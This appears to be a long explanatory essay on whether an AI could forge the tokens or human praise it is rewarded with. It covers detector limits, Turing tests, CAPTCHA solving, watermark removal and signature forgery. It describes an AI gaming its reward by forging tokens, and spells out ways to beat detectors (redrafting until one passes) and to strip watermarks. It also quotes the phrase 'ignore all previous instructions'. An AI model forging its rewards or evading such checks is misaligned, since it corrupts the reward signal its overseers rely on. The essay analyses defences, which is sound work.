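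Those errors helped the attacker. If a chip gives different answers to the same challenge, the race must have been close, which reveals something about the size of the lead as well as its direction. Rührmair and colleagues had suggested exploiting this, and Becker presented an attack that did. Such an attack would not work on a chip that never made errors. But *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes a way to pick challenges that expose the arbiters individually even in a perfectly reliable chip, and confirms the attack on real hardware. Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to attack several designs faster and at larger sizes than before, in simulation and with data from real chips.

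Fei and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a designer proposes a chip and shows that existing attacks fail, and then someone builds an attack for that chip. The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. The CT-PUF had no published break when they wrote, so they tried to assess it without one. They simulated at least a million chips of the same design, grouped those that gave the same response to a known challenge, and measured how closely the chips in each group agreed on new challenges. Knowing one response made the others partly predictable. They infer that the CT-PUF seems secure only because nobody has yet built the right attack. Their calculation doesn't supply that attack, and a slight bias might be hard to turn into accurate predictions, but a well-designed cipher wouldn't show a measurable bias after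 a single observation.

New designs still make the older kind of claim. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) defines resistance to mean that no model can learn the responses. Among the methods it tested, decision trees, random forests and a related method called gradient boosting predicted individual response bits with about 50% to 52% accuracy. These results don't show how close the chip is to being broken, because attacks on these devices rarely improve gradually. According to Fei and colleagues, a failed attack typically scores between 50% and 60%, while a successful one jumps above 90%.

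### "Not even by the manufacturer"

Some PUFs avoid the prediction problem by changing what the forger sees or what there is to learn. A chip can pass its responses through a one-way hash function before releasing them, which defeats these attacks as long as the hash function remains secure and the forger can't probe the signals inside the chip. Rührmair and colleagues also mention devices with very high information content, whose responses are independent of one another. No amount of skill would help a forger predict an unread response from the ones it had read, so that part of the protection is capability-invariant. But the device must also be slow to read, or the forger could copy out every response, and a forger with a better microscope might be able to bypass the slow readout.

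*Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm* (2025) repeats the common claim that even the manufacturer of an optical PUF cannot reproduce it. Manufacturers have no way to place every scattering particle where they want it. But, as with banknotes, no known physical law forbids a copy, and the copy need only be good enough for the office's camera. In practice, the claim means that nobody can make a copy with present tools, and a superhuman forger might well have better ones.

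### What cost, delay and detection still buy

Physical protections can still help against an AI of moderate ability. Such an AI might know how to reproduce a banknote but still need a press, restricted materials and people to help it, which would take time and leave traces. Similarly, the features on dollar notes didn't deter professional counterfeiters much, but the National Research Council found that these counterfeiters' impact had stayed low, which it credited to law enforcement, attention to how foreign businesses handle cash, and new note designs.

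Detection doesn't have to be certain to discourage forgery. Suppose every token is worth the same to the AI and, if caught with a false one, it loses that token and the next 99. If p is the chance of detection, a forgery gains the AI 1 − p tokens on average and loses it 99p, so forging stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 1%. Like Bostrom's calculation, this one fails once the AI can make tokens freely.

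Delaying forgers also helps, if the office can switch to a new design before they learn to copy the old one. The feed-forward chip lasted four years, which would be ample for tokens that expired after a month but no use for tokens that the AI valued forever. United States currency has this problem because old notes keep their value when a new series appears, so a forger can choose to imitate the easier design.

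## Can detectors and behavioural checks tell a real human reward from an imitation?

An issuer can examine banknotes and chips, but an AI might instead value something that people give one another freely, such as praise or conversation. Suppose the AI at the research company wants a human to tell it each evening that it has done well. The office could send a typed message or a recorded voice note, or an employee could chat with the AI for a few minutes. The verifier then has to judge whether a person produced the words, and a forgery is machine-made praise that the verifier accepts as human.

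### How far apart are the real and the fake?

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) treats this kind of judgement as deciding which of two lotteries produced a message. One lottery produces genuine messages and the other produces imitations, and each assigns a probability to every possible message. The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how much the lotteries differ. It is half the sum, over all possible messages, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. TV is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no message could come from both.

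A detector gives each message a score for how human it seems. Its AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that it scores a random genuine message above a random fake, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

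AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

The formula follows from a simpler limit, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) also uses. At any threshold, the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine messages it wrongly rejects by at most TV. If the first share is plotted against the second, this limits the area under the curve to at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. The simpler limit is more useful to an office that doesn't want to reject its own employees' messages.

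| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible error rate on an even mix of real and fake | Most fakes a detector can catch if it rejects 1% of genuine messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% | 11% |

These limits hold even for a detector with unlimited computation and perfect knowledge of both lotteries. A capability-invariant protection would place a bound like this on the forger, but this one restricts the verifier and tightens as the forger improves, because a better imitator lowers TV. The protection is therefore capability-relative. Sadasivan and colleagues report simulations and estimates suggesting that more advanced language models can have a smaller TV from human text, though they say that TV is hard to estimate from samples. They add that a forger can train a model to mimic a particular group of people. The office's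 AI would need to imitate only the few employees who send it praise.

### Does it help to collect more messages?

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a verifier rarely has to judge from a single message. Suppose the employee only ever writes "Great work" (60% of the time) or "Well done" (40%), while the forger uses each phrase half the time. TV is then 0.1, and a verifier who sees one message can be right at most 55% of the time. In 100 messages from the same source, the employee would write "Great work" about 60 times and the forger about 50, so a verifier who uses 55 as the cutoff is right about 84% of the time. With 1,000 messages and a cutoff of 550, the verifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

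In general, the number of independent messages needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a forger who reduces TV from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the verifier collect about 100 times as many. As long as TV stays above zero, some finite number of messages is enough. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two passages instead of one.

The method fails if TV is exactly zero. It also needs more messages if they depend on one another, as they would if the employee picked a phrase on Monday and repeated it all week. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a language model could ever match human writing exactly, because people are so diverse. That is a good reason to expect TV to stay above zero, but delay is a more practical problem for the office. At one message a day, collecting 100 messages takes more than three months, and by then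 the AI has already received the forged rewards.

The calculation also assumes that all the messages come from one source. If the AI forges only one message in ten, at random, the TV between its mixture and an honest stream is a tenth as large, so the verifier needs about 100 times as many messages. Even then, the verifier can conclude only that some of them were false. The AI can also count the employee's messages, find that the employee prefers "Great work", and adjust its own proportions to match.

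### Can a person tell by asking questions?

A verifier reading a finished message has only the evidence it contains, but in a live conversation the verifier can choose each question based on the last answer. Schnell shows that the same limit applies to any given way of asking questions, but the questioner can look for the one that makes TV as large as possible. The best test that allows adapting is at least as good as the best fixed questionnaire, because a fixed questionnaire is one of the options.

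The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is a conversation of this kind. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analyses 1,023 games played by 284 undergraduates and online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of its games with similar instructions. Without the persona, they chose the two models in only 36% and 38% of games. They chose ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, in 23%, so they weren't just guessing.

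Interrogators were still often fooled when they had more time. In a 15-minute version with 205 new participants, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and ELIZA won 17%. People who knew more about language models did not do consistently better. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tricks worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. None of the interrogators had practised with feedback or stood to win money for a correct answer, so an office with trained staff might do better.

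A smaller experiment in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result. The researchers expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

The AI might want praise from one particular person, whom the verifier knows well. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues who chatted with both the system and the author correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the choice was between the system and a friend pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, but with so few rounds, only a large difference would have been detectable.

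The rules of that game also limited players to set topics, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and barred questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" A real verifier could ask about the birthday, but the answer would work as a password, protecting the office only until the AI read it in somebody's messages.

Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best system's spoken replies to be human 37.8% of the time in English and 36.6% in Chinese, compared with 86.7% and 70.0% for human speakers. Some of the systems tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the gap may have narrowed. An office that relied on these judges would also reject about 13% of its genuine voice notes in English and 30% in Chinese.

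Software can find evidence that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether various programs could pick the conversation with the human witness in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of the same games.

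A program's AUROC is its success rate at telling a random genuine item from a random fake. If these pairs were like random ones, Sadasivan and colleagues' formula implies that TV was at least about 0.54. So these models fooled people in conversation while still writing quite differently from them, and people's failure to spot a model in a Turing test doesn't show that TV is small. But the office would usually have to judge one conversation rather than a pair, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77%.

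### What happens when the forger can practise?

GPTZero's score measures its performance on forgeries that somebody had already collected. The best detectors in the experiment were newer than the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues suggest that these detectors may have seen similar output in training. Against ELIZA, which writes nothing like a modern language model, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time. But when the AI witness adopted a persona, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's changed little.

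A forger who can test its work against the detector can look for these weaknesses. Suppose the office's detector rejects 99% of machine-written messages, and the AI has a copy of it. The AI can write drafts until one passes. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of passing, the AI needs 100 drafts on average, and 459 drafts give it a 99% chance that at least one passes. The 99% rejection rate is accurate for machine-written messages on average, but the AI submits only a draft that has already passed. Testing a detector on past forgeries therefore shows only how well it works against the forgers who made them.

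Keeping the detector private and limiting the number of attempts would slow the AI down. But if the AI can see which messages the office accepts, it can still learn from those decisions, much as an attacker learns to predict a chip's behaviour from its responses.

Making the detector stricter can also lead it to reject more genuine human writing. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as machine-written. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged 11.6%. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. An office with a similar detector might reject an employee's own praise and accept a version that a chatbot had polished.

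CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, so the protection they offer depends on the programs' ability. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, including distorted text, sliders and jigsaws. On uncluttered web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 read every distorted text correctly but solved only 55.5% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. Scores fell when the test also checked whether the pattern of clicks and drags was plausible.

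Those were general-purpose systems. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model, specifically on CAPTCHAs raised its success rate on the same test from 39.3% to 84.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% on that test. If a check on mouse movements were added, a forger could train for that too.

### Could AI companies mark what their systems write?

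The makers of AI systems could help the verifier by watermarking their output. One common method uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort words into two lists, then makes the model choose more often from one of them. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the words from that list. If every AI system watermarked its output, the office could treat an unmarked message as human-written.

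Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output noticeably worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two premises:

- The attacker can judge how good any output is as a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from one good output to practically any other.

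The attacker replaces a few words at random, keeps the change if the text is no worse, and repeats. A watermark detector must rarely flag unmarked text, so marked texts can make up only a small fraction of all the good responses. So after enough changes, the attacker very likely has an unmarked one. The final text may say something different from the original, since it only has to be as good a response. The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermark the text carries.

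Zhang and colleagues removed three published watermarks from text written by Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model. For one of them, the detector's average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4, acting as a judge, only slightly preferred the watermarked originals. Sadasivan and colleagues ran text repeatedly through a paraphrasing program, which cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of human text.

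The premises can fail when a question has only one good answer, because no series of small changes leads to another, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues expect their premises to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good response can generally recognise one. An AI forging its own praise would have little trouble satisfying either premise, since praise can be worded in many ways. It could also use a model that adds no watermark. Weaker watermarks, which survive only specified kinds of editing, would still catch a forger who copied a chatbot's words unchanged.

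The office could instead watermark its employees' genuine messages. The AI would then have to add a mark rather than remove one, which the impossibility proof doesn't cover. But Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out a watermark's favoured words by querying the marked model many times, then write text that the detector accepts as marked. Each genuine message would give the AI another sample to study. A digital signature is designed to avoid this weakness, because only the holder of a secret key can compute the signature for a given message.

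### What does a signed message prove?

Content credentials are signed records of how a photograph, recording or document was made. They follow a technical standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. With these records, a verifier no longer has to infer a file's origin from its style. Schnell explains that such a record gives the verifier additional evidence, though the limit on detectors still applies, and that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

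Suppose an employee's phone signs voice notes as it records them. If the signature scheme is secure, a valid signature shows that the phone's key signed that recording and that nobody has altered it since. But the phone would also validly sign a recording of synthetic praise played through a loudspeaker, and a camera would sign a photograph of a screen. A signed text message doesn't show whether the employee wrote it, pasted it from a chatbot, or left the phone unlocked and someone else sent it.

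Some of these cases are also hard to classify. Schnell used AI systems to suggest structures for his own article, draft parts of it and criticise the result, but he rewrote most sections and takes responsibility for the whole. He argues that no single label, "human" or "AI", describes such a history. An employee might also ask a chatbot for a few kind words, read them, agree with them and send them. The message would carry the same signature as one the employee had written. It would be a real reward for an AI that values a person's approval, but not for one that values words a person composed.

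The office could avoid the question of authorship by defining the reward as a person's decision to approve the day's work, which the employee records by signing a short standard message with a cryptographic key. Even a perfect imitation of the employee's style would then gain the AI nothing, because it would need the key. The verifier would have to know who can use the key, and what the device showed the employee or its microphone picked up when it signed.

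## How do cryptographic tokens and signatures make forgery hard?

The office can turn its approval of a day's work into a cryptographic token either by releasing a secret number it prepared in advance or by signing a new message each evening. Anyone, including the AI, can check either kind of token, and both rely on a one-way function.

### Secret numbers and published hashes

The first scheme works like this:

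1. Before the AI starts work, the office draws 10,000 random 256-bit numbers and locks them in its vault.
2. It computes the hash of each number and publishes the 10,000 hashes in order.
3. Each time it approves a day's work, it releases the next number.
4. The verifier hashes that number and accepts it if the result matches the next hash on the list.

The list takes up 320 kilobytes. The verifier keeps no secrets, so letting the AI read all its data does no harm. Leslie Lamport's *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* uses a one-way function in the same way to check passwords. An intruder can read all of the system's data and eavesdrop on logins without learning how to log in. The office must still stop the AI from changing the list, because an AI that added the hash of a number it chose would have a valid token.

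The list can be much shorter. Rivest and Shamir's *PayWord and MicroMint* presents schemes for very small payments that replace slower public-key operations with hashes wherever possible. In O'Toole's (1995) summary of PayWord, the payer hashes a random number repeatedly to make a chain, signs the last value, and then pays a cent at a time by revealing the earlier values in reverse order. The office could do the same with a chain of 10,000 links and publish only the last value. Each token would hash to the one before it, so the verifier would need to store only the latest. But anyone who learned the starting number could compute every token.

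Publishing the hashes lets the AI test guesses on its own computers. If it computes 2¹⁰⁰ hashes and compares each one with the whole list, its chance of finding a match is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴ / 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁴³, assuming the hash function has no weakness. The office can make the chance 10,000 times smaller by hashing each secret together with its position on the list, because each hash the AI computes then tests only one entry.

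### How long would guessing take?

Bruce Schneier argued in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that any machine trying all 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets would run out of energy before finishing. His argument relies on the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites a 2012 experiment that confirmed the principle.

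At 3.2 degrees above absolute zero, Schneier's figure for the background temperature of the universe, the limit is about 3.1 × 10⁻²³ joules. Counting through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, with only one erasure for each, would take 3.5 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use its entire output for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ years, or about 20 billion times the age of the universe. Schneier calculated that 32 years of the Sun's output could drive a counter up to 2¹⁹², with nothing left over for useful work. (He used kT in place of kT ln 2, which makes his energy costs about 44% higher.)

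In a mailing-list message, *septillion operations per second*, Goldberg (2001) objected that Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can in principle use less energy than the limit suggests. A superhuman engineer might build one, but it would still have to carry out the steps. If 10³⁰ machines each tested 10¹⁵ numbers a second, they would need almost 4 × 10²⁴ years to test them all.

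Quantum computers can search in far fewer steps using Grover's algorithm, which starts with every candidate equally likely and shifts some of the probability onto the right one at each step. With four candidates, one step finds the answer with certainty. An ordinary search of N candidates takes N/2 steps on average, whereas Grover's algorithm takes about (π/4)√N. For a 256-bit secret, that is about 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps, a little under 2¹²⁸, so cryptographers say that Grover's algorithm halves the bits of security.

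The energy limit does almost nothing to prevent a search of 2¹²⁸ steps. At one erasure per step, the search would use about 10¹⁶ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in four months. Time is the bigger obstacle. Zalka proved in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that no quantum algorithm can do this kind of search in fewer steps, and that sharing the work among S machines makes it only √S times faster. A quantum computer running at a billion steps a second would need about 8 × 10²¹ years to find the secret, and a trillion of them sharing the work would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years.

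Each quantum step also takes a lot of computation, because quantum computers have to correct errors constantly. Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3*, designed a circuit for reversing SHA-256, a common hash function. They estimated that, with error correction, the attack would take as much work as 2¹⁶⁶ hash computations, about 275 billion times the 2¹²⁸ that the number of steps alone would suggest. But they warn that advances in quantum computing could invalidate their assumptions about the hardware. An office worried about a superhuman engineer should therefore ignore this extra work and assume that an attack takes only 2¹²⁸ steps.

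All of these figures assume that the AI can do no better than try one candidate after another. Zalka treats the function as a black box, and he notes that people who can see how a function works can often find the right input quickly. Hash functions are published, so the AI can see how they work. Suppose the office used a "hash" that multiplies a number by 3 and keeps the last 256 bits. There would still be 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets, but the AI could reverse the function with one multiplication.

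Something like this has already happened to other parts of cryptography. Shor's algorithm, another quantum method, factors large numbers by exploiting their mathematical structure rather than searching through candidates. Patton and Schwabe (2025) write in *Prepping for post-quantum* that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break all the public-key cryptography then in use. As with the substitution cipher, counting the possible keys would not have revealed the weakness. Similarly, the energy and time limits for a hash function apply only to guessing, and would not apply to a forger who found a better method.

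### Signing each token

With a published list, the office has to decide in advance how many tokens it might want, and a random number carries no information about who earned it or why. With a digital signature, the office can instead write a message such as "Token 4,817, for copy 12" and compute a signature for it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In a note on his report *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function*, Lamport recalls that Whitfield Diffie described the problem of digital signatures to him around 1975 and that he proposed a solution on the spot. It was the first digital signature algorithm, but it was "not very practical" because it needed perhaps 64 bits of published key for every bit signed.

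Suppose the office wants to sign a message of three bits. It draws six random secrets, two for each position, and publishes their hashes as its public key. To sign 101, it reveals one secret from each pair:

| Position | Secret that stands for 0 | Secret that stands for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | kept | revealed |
| Second bit | revealed | kept |
| Third bit | kept | revealed |

The verifier hashes the three revealed secrets and compares the results with the public key. To turn 101 into 100, an AI would need the other secret for the third bit. The office has published only that secret's hash, so the AI would have to reverse the hash function.

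The office can use each set of secrets only once. If it signed 101 and later signed 110 with the same set, it would reveal both secrets for each of the second and third bits. The AI could then sign 100 and 111 itself.

For a longer message, the office first hashes it to 256 bits and signs the hash. The public key is then 512 hashes, or about 16 kilobytes, and the signature is about 8 kilobytes. The hash function must now also be collision resistant, because a signature on one message is also valid for any other message with the same hash.

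A hash tree, invented by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the office publish one short key for many messages. With four one-time public keys, the office hashes each key, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into a single value called the root, which is all it publishes. To sign with the third key, it sends the signature, the third public key, the hash of the fourth key, and the combined hash of the first two. The verifier can then recompute the root and check that it matches the published one, which shows that the third key belongs to the office. To substitute its own key, the AI would have to find one that led to the same root.

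A tree of 16,384 keys would last nearly 45 years at one token a day. Each signature would need only 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes, and the whole package would be about 25 kilobytes. The office must keep track of which keys it has used, because if it restored its computer from an old backup and signed again with a used key, it would reveal more secrets from the same set. Another design avoids preparing all the keys in advance. Rompel explains in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990) that Naor and Yung had the signer use each key to sign both the message and the hash of a fresh set, so the supply of keys never runs out.

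### What counts as forging a signature?

The standard definition of a secure signature scheme comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It takes the form of a game:

1. The office generates a secret key and a public key at random and gives the forger the public key.
2. The forger asks for signatures on any messages it likes. It can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
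3. The forger produces a message and a signature.
4. The forger wins if the signature is valid and the office never signed that message.

The scheme is unforgeable if every forger with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. A forger can win without finding the secret key, even if its message is nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues call forging a signature on such an arbitrary message existential forgery, and remark that it may be only a minor nuisance to the signer. It would be a disaster for an office that pays in signed random numbers, because any new number with a valid signature would be worth a day's pay.

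A simplified version of RSA, a signature scheme, shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the office publishes the number 33, and a signature is valid if its cube, divided by 33, leaves the message as the remainder. Signing a given message requires a secret exponent, but the AI can work backwards by choosing the signature first. It picks 5, cubes it to get 125, and finds a remainder of 26. So 5 is a valid signature on 26, and the AI got it without asking the office for anything.

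A counterfeiter who has genuine tokens can do even more, because multiplying their signatures can produce a valid new one. The office's signatures on 2 and 3 are 29 and 9. Multiplying them gives 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33, and 30 is a valid signature on 6. The same tricks would work with a real modulus, which would be hundreds of digits long. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to accept only messages with a long checksum, so that an accidental message almost never qualifies.

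In the second step of the game, the office signs whatever the AI asks it to. A real office wouldn't do that, but some signers have little control over what they sign. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. The AI might have similar influence over the office if each token included the title of the report that earned it. A scheme that passes this test is safe whatever titles the AI chooses.

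### What about copies of a genuine token?

Passing on a signature that the office really made doesn't win the game. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to passing around an authentic handwritten signature, which isn't forgery either. So a signature doesn't stop copy 12 of the AI from sharing token 4,817 with the other copies. With money, this is called double spending.

If the AI has to hand in a token to get its reward, the office can keep a list of used tokens. The verifier rejects a token if its signature is invalid or its serial number is on the list. Otherwise it adds the number to the list and gives the reward. It has to check and record the number in a single step, or two copies of the AI could submit the same token at the same time and both get rewarded. Verifiers in different places would have to share one list for the same reason.

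The list should contain serial numbers, not signatures. Some schemes, including the one Goldwasser and colleagues propose, allow many valid signatures on the same message. An AI that turned one valid signature into another for the same message wouldn't have won the game, but a verifier that checked only for repeated signatures would pay it twice.

A spent-token list gives up some of the benefits of public verification, because the AI can check the signature itself but has to ask the office whether a token is still good, and the office could lie. A shared ledger avoids this. Many participants keep the same public record of who holds each token, a holder transfers a token by signing a new entry, and everyone ignores any attempt by the previous holder to transfer it again. The participants have to agree on which entry came first. Bitcoin uses proof of work to settle this, so a forger with more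 computing power than all the honest participants combined could rewrite recent entries and spend a token again without forging any signature. For one company paying its own AI, a list is simpler and doesn't depend on who has more computing power.

A list or ledger would not help with Bostrom's AI, because it values the keys themselves and never has to hand them in. The designers would have to build the protection into the AI's goal, for instance by having each copy value only messages that name it as the recipient. Similarly, in PayWord the payer signs a promise to one particular vendor. But two running copies that were both named "copy 12" could still share a token.

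### What does a security proof prove?

Lamport's scheme comes with a proof that forging a signature is at least about as hard as reversing the hash function. Cryptographers call such a proof a reduction. Suppose a program sees the six hashes in the three-bit example, gets a signature on one message of its choice, and then forges a signature on another with probability p. Somebody who wants to reverse a hash value y, without knowing the secret that produced it, can use the program as follows:

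1. Draw five random secrets, hash them, and put y in a randomly chosen place among the five hashes.
2. Give the program all six values as if they were the office's public key.
3. When the program asks for a signature, answer with the known secrets. Half the time this is possible. The other half, the answer would need the secret behind y, and the attempt fails.
4. If the program forges a signature on a different message, look for a number in it that hashes to y. The two messages differ in at least one of three positions, so y is in such a position at least a third of the time.

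The program can't avoid y, because y looks like any other hash. The method therefore reverses y with probability at least p × 1/2 × 1/3 = p/6. For a 256-bit message, the bound is p/512. So if nobody can reverse the hash function with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in a given time, nobody, not even a superhuman forger, can forge one of these signatures with probability above 2⁻⁹¹ in about the same time.

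The proof doesn't establish that the hash function is hard to reverse. It also covers only what the forger can do within the game, so it doesn't rule out forgery by an AI that steals the secrets. The details of the game also matter a great deal, as a scheme Michael Rabin proposed in 1979 shows.

In Rabin's scheme, the office multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. A signature on a message is a square root of it, where only the remainder after division by the public number counts. Finding square roots in this arithmetic is as hard as factoring the public number, because a program that can forge signatures can also be used to find the factors. For example, if the public number is 77, which is 7 × 11, squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. The square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program receives only 23, with no indication that it came from 10, so half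 the time it will return 32 or 45, either of which reveals a factor. If it returns 45, adding 10 gives 55, and the largest number that divides both 55 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

But the AI doesn't need a forging program to do this. It can ask the office to sign 23, and if the office replies with 45, the AI has the office's secret key. The same steps that prove the scheme secure against a forger who only watches also break it when the forger can choose a message. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a scheme that is as hard to forge as factoring and also withstands chosen messages, a combination they say researchers had believed impossible. Their scheme first authenticates a random value and then uses that value to authenticate the message, so the signer's answers don't help anyone factor the signer's public numbers.

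Goldwasser and colleagues' proof assumes that factoring, or a similar problem, is hard. Later researchers needed only weaker assumptions, and Rompel found the weakest possible one by proving that secure signature schemes exist exactly when one-way functions do.

The proof that a secure scheme must contain a one-way function is short. Anyone who could reverse the function that turns the office's random choices into its public key could find choices that would have produced that key, and compute a working secret key from them. The same argument applies to the published list of hashes, since anyone who could work back from the list to numbers that fit it would have valid tokens.

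The other direction is much harder, because a one-way function can be useless as a hash function. Rompel gives the example of a function that takes two inputs, scrambles the first irreversibly, and ignores the second. It is one-way, but anyone can change the second input and get the same output. If the office hashed its messages with this function, the AI could alter part of a signed message and the signature would still be valid. Rompel shows how to convert any one-way function into one for which other inputs with the same output are hard to find. He first makes some of them hard to find, then most, then all but a negligible fraction, and finally shortens the output so that it can serve as a hash. The rest of the signature scheme follows from Naor and Yung's method.

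*Threshold Signatures from One-Way Functions* (Branco and Malavolta, 2025) extends this result to signatures that require several signers. The office could give keys to five employees and make a token valid only if any three of them signed it, so one stolen key wouldn't be enough to forge one. Such a scheme needs no stronger assumption than an ordinary signature does.

The office therefore doesn't have to rely on factoring, or on any other problem whose mathematical structure a quantum computer or a clever AI might exploit. Any one-way function will do in principle, although Rompel's general construction is far too cumbersome for daily use and practical schemes rely on a particular hash function such as SHA-256. If that function turned out to be easy to reverse, the office could switch to another. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they don't, no publicly checkable signature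 or list of hashes could keep out a forger who knew how to reverse the functions used to make it.

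## Why is computational hardness only assumed, and which assumptions are weakest?

A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Sudoku on boards of any size is in NP, because a program can check a completed grid quickly. Most researchers believe that no program can solve some NP problems in polynomial time, which would make P and NP different, but nobody has proved it.

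Forging a token that anyone can check is also a problem in NP. If P equals NP, the AI can quickly answer questions such as "Is there a valid signature on this message that begins with 0?" If the answer is yes, it asks whether one begins with 00. If not, it asks whether one begins with 10. A 64-byte signature has 512 bits, so after about 512 questions the AI has a valid one. A proof that no polynomial-time program can forge a signature would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. The argument doesn't apply to random numbers that the office checks against a private list, because the AI can't run that check itself.

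Even if P equals NP, forgery could be impractical. A method that took n²⁰ steps to find an n-bit secret would count as polynomial, but it would need 2¹⁶⁰ steps for a 256-bit secret.

To prove security, mathematicians would have to show that every possible program that breaks the scheme is slow, including programs nobody has thought of. They are far from doing so. In 2022 the best general result for an explicitly described function showed that a circuit computing it needs slightly more than three logic gates per bit of input. For 256 bits that is about 800 gates, while the office wants a guarantee of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

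Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained part of the difficulty in the 1990s. Many hardness proofs rely on a feature that random functions have and easily computed functions lack. But if sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, people can use them to build easily computed functions that no fast test can tell from random ones. A feature that a fast test can recognise then can't separate the two groups. So if cryptography is as strong as people hope, many of the obvious ways to prove its strength will fail.

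### Five possible worlds

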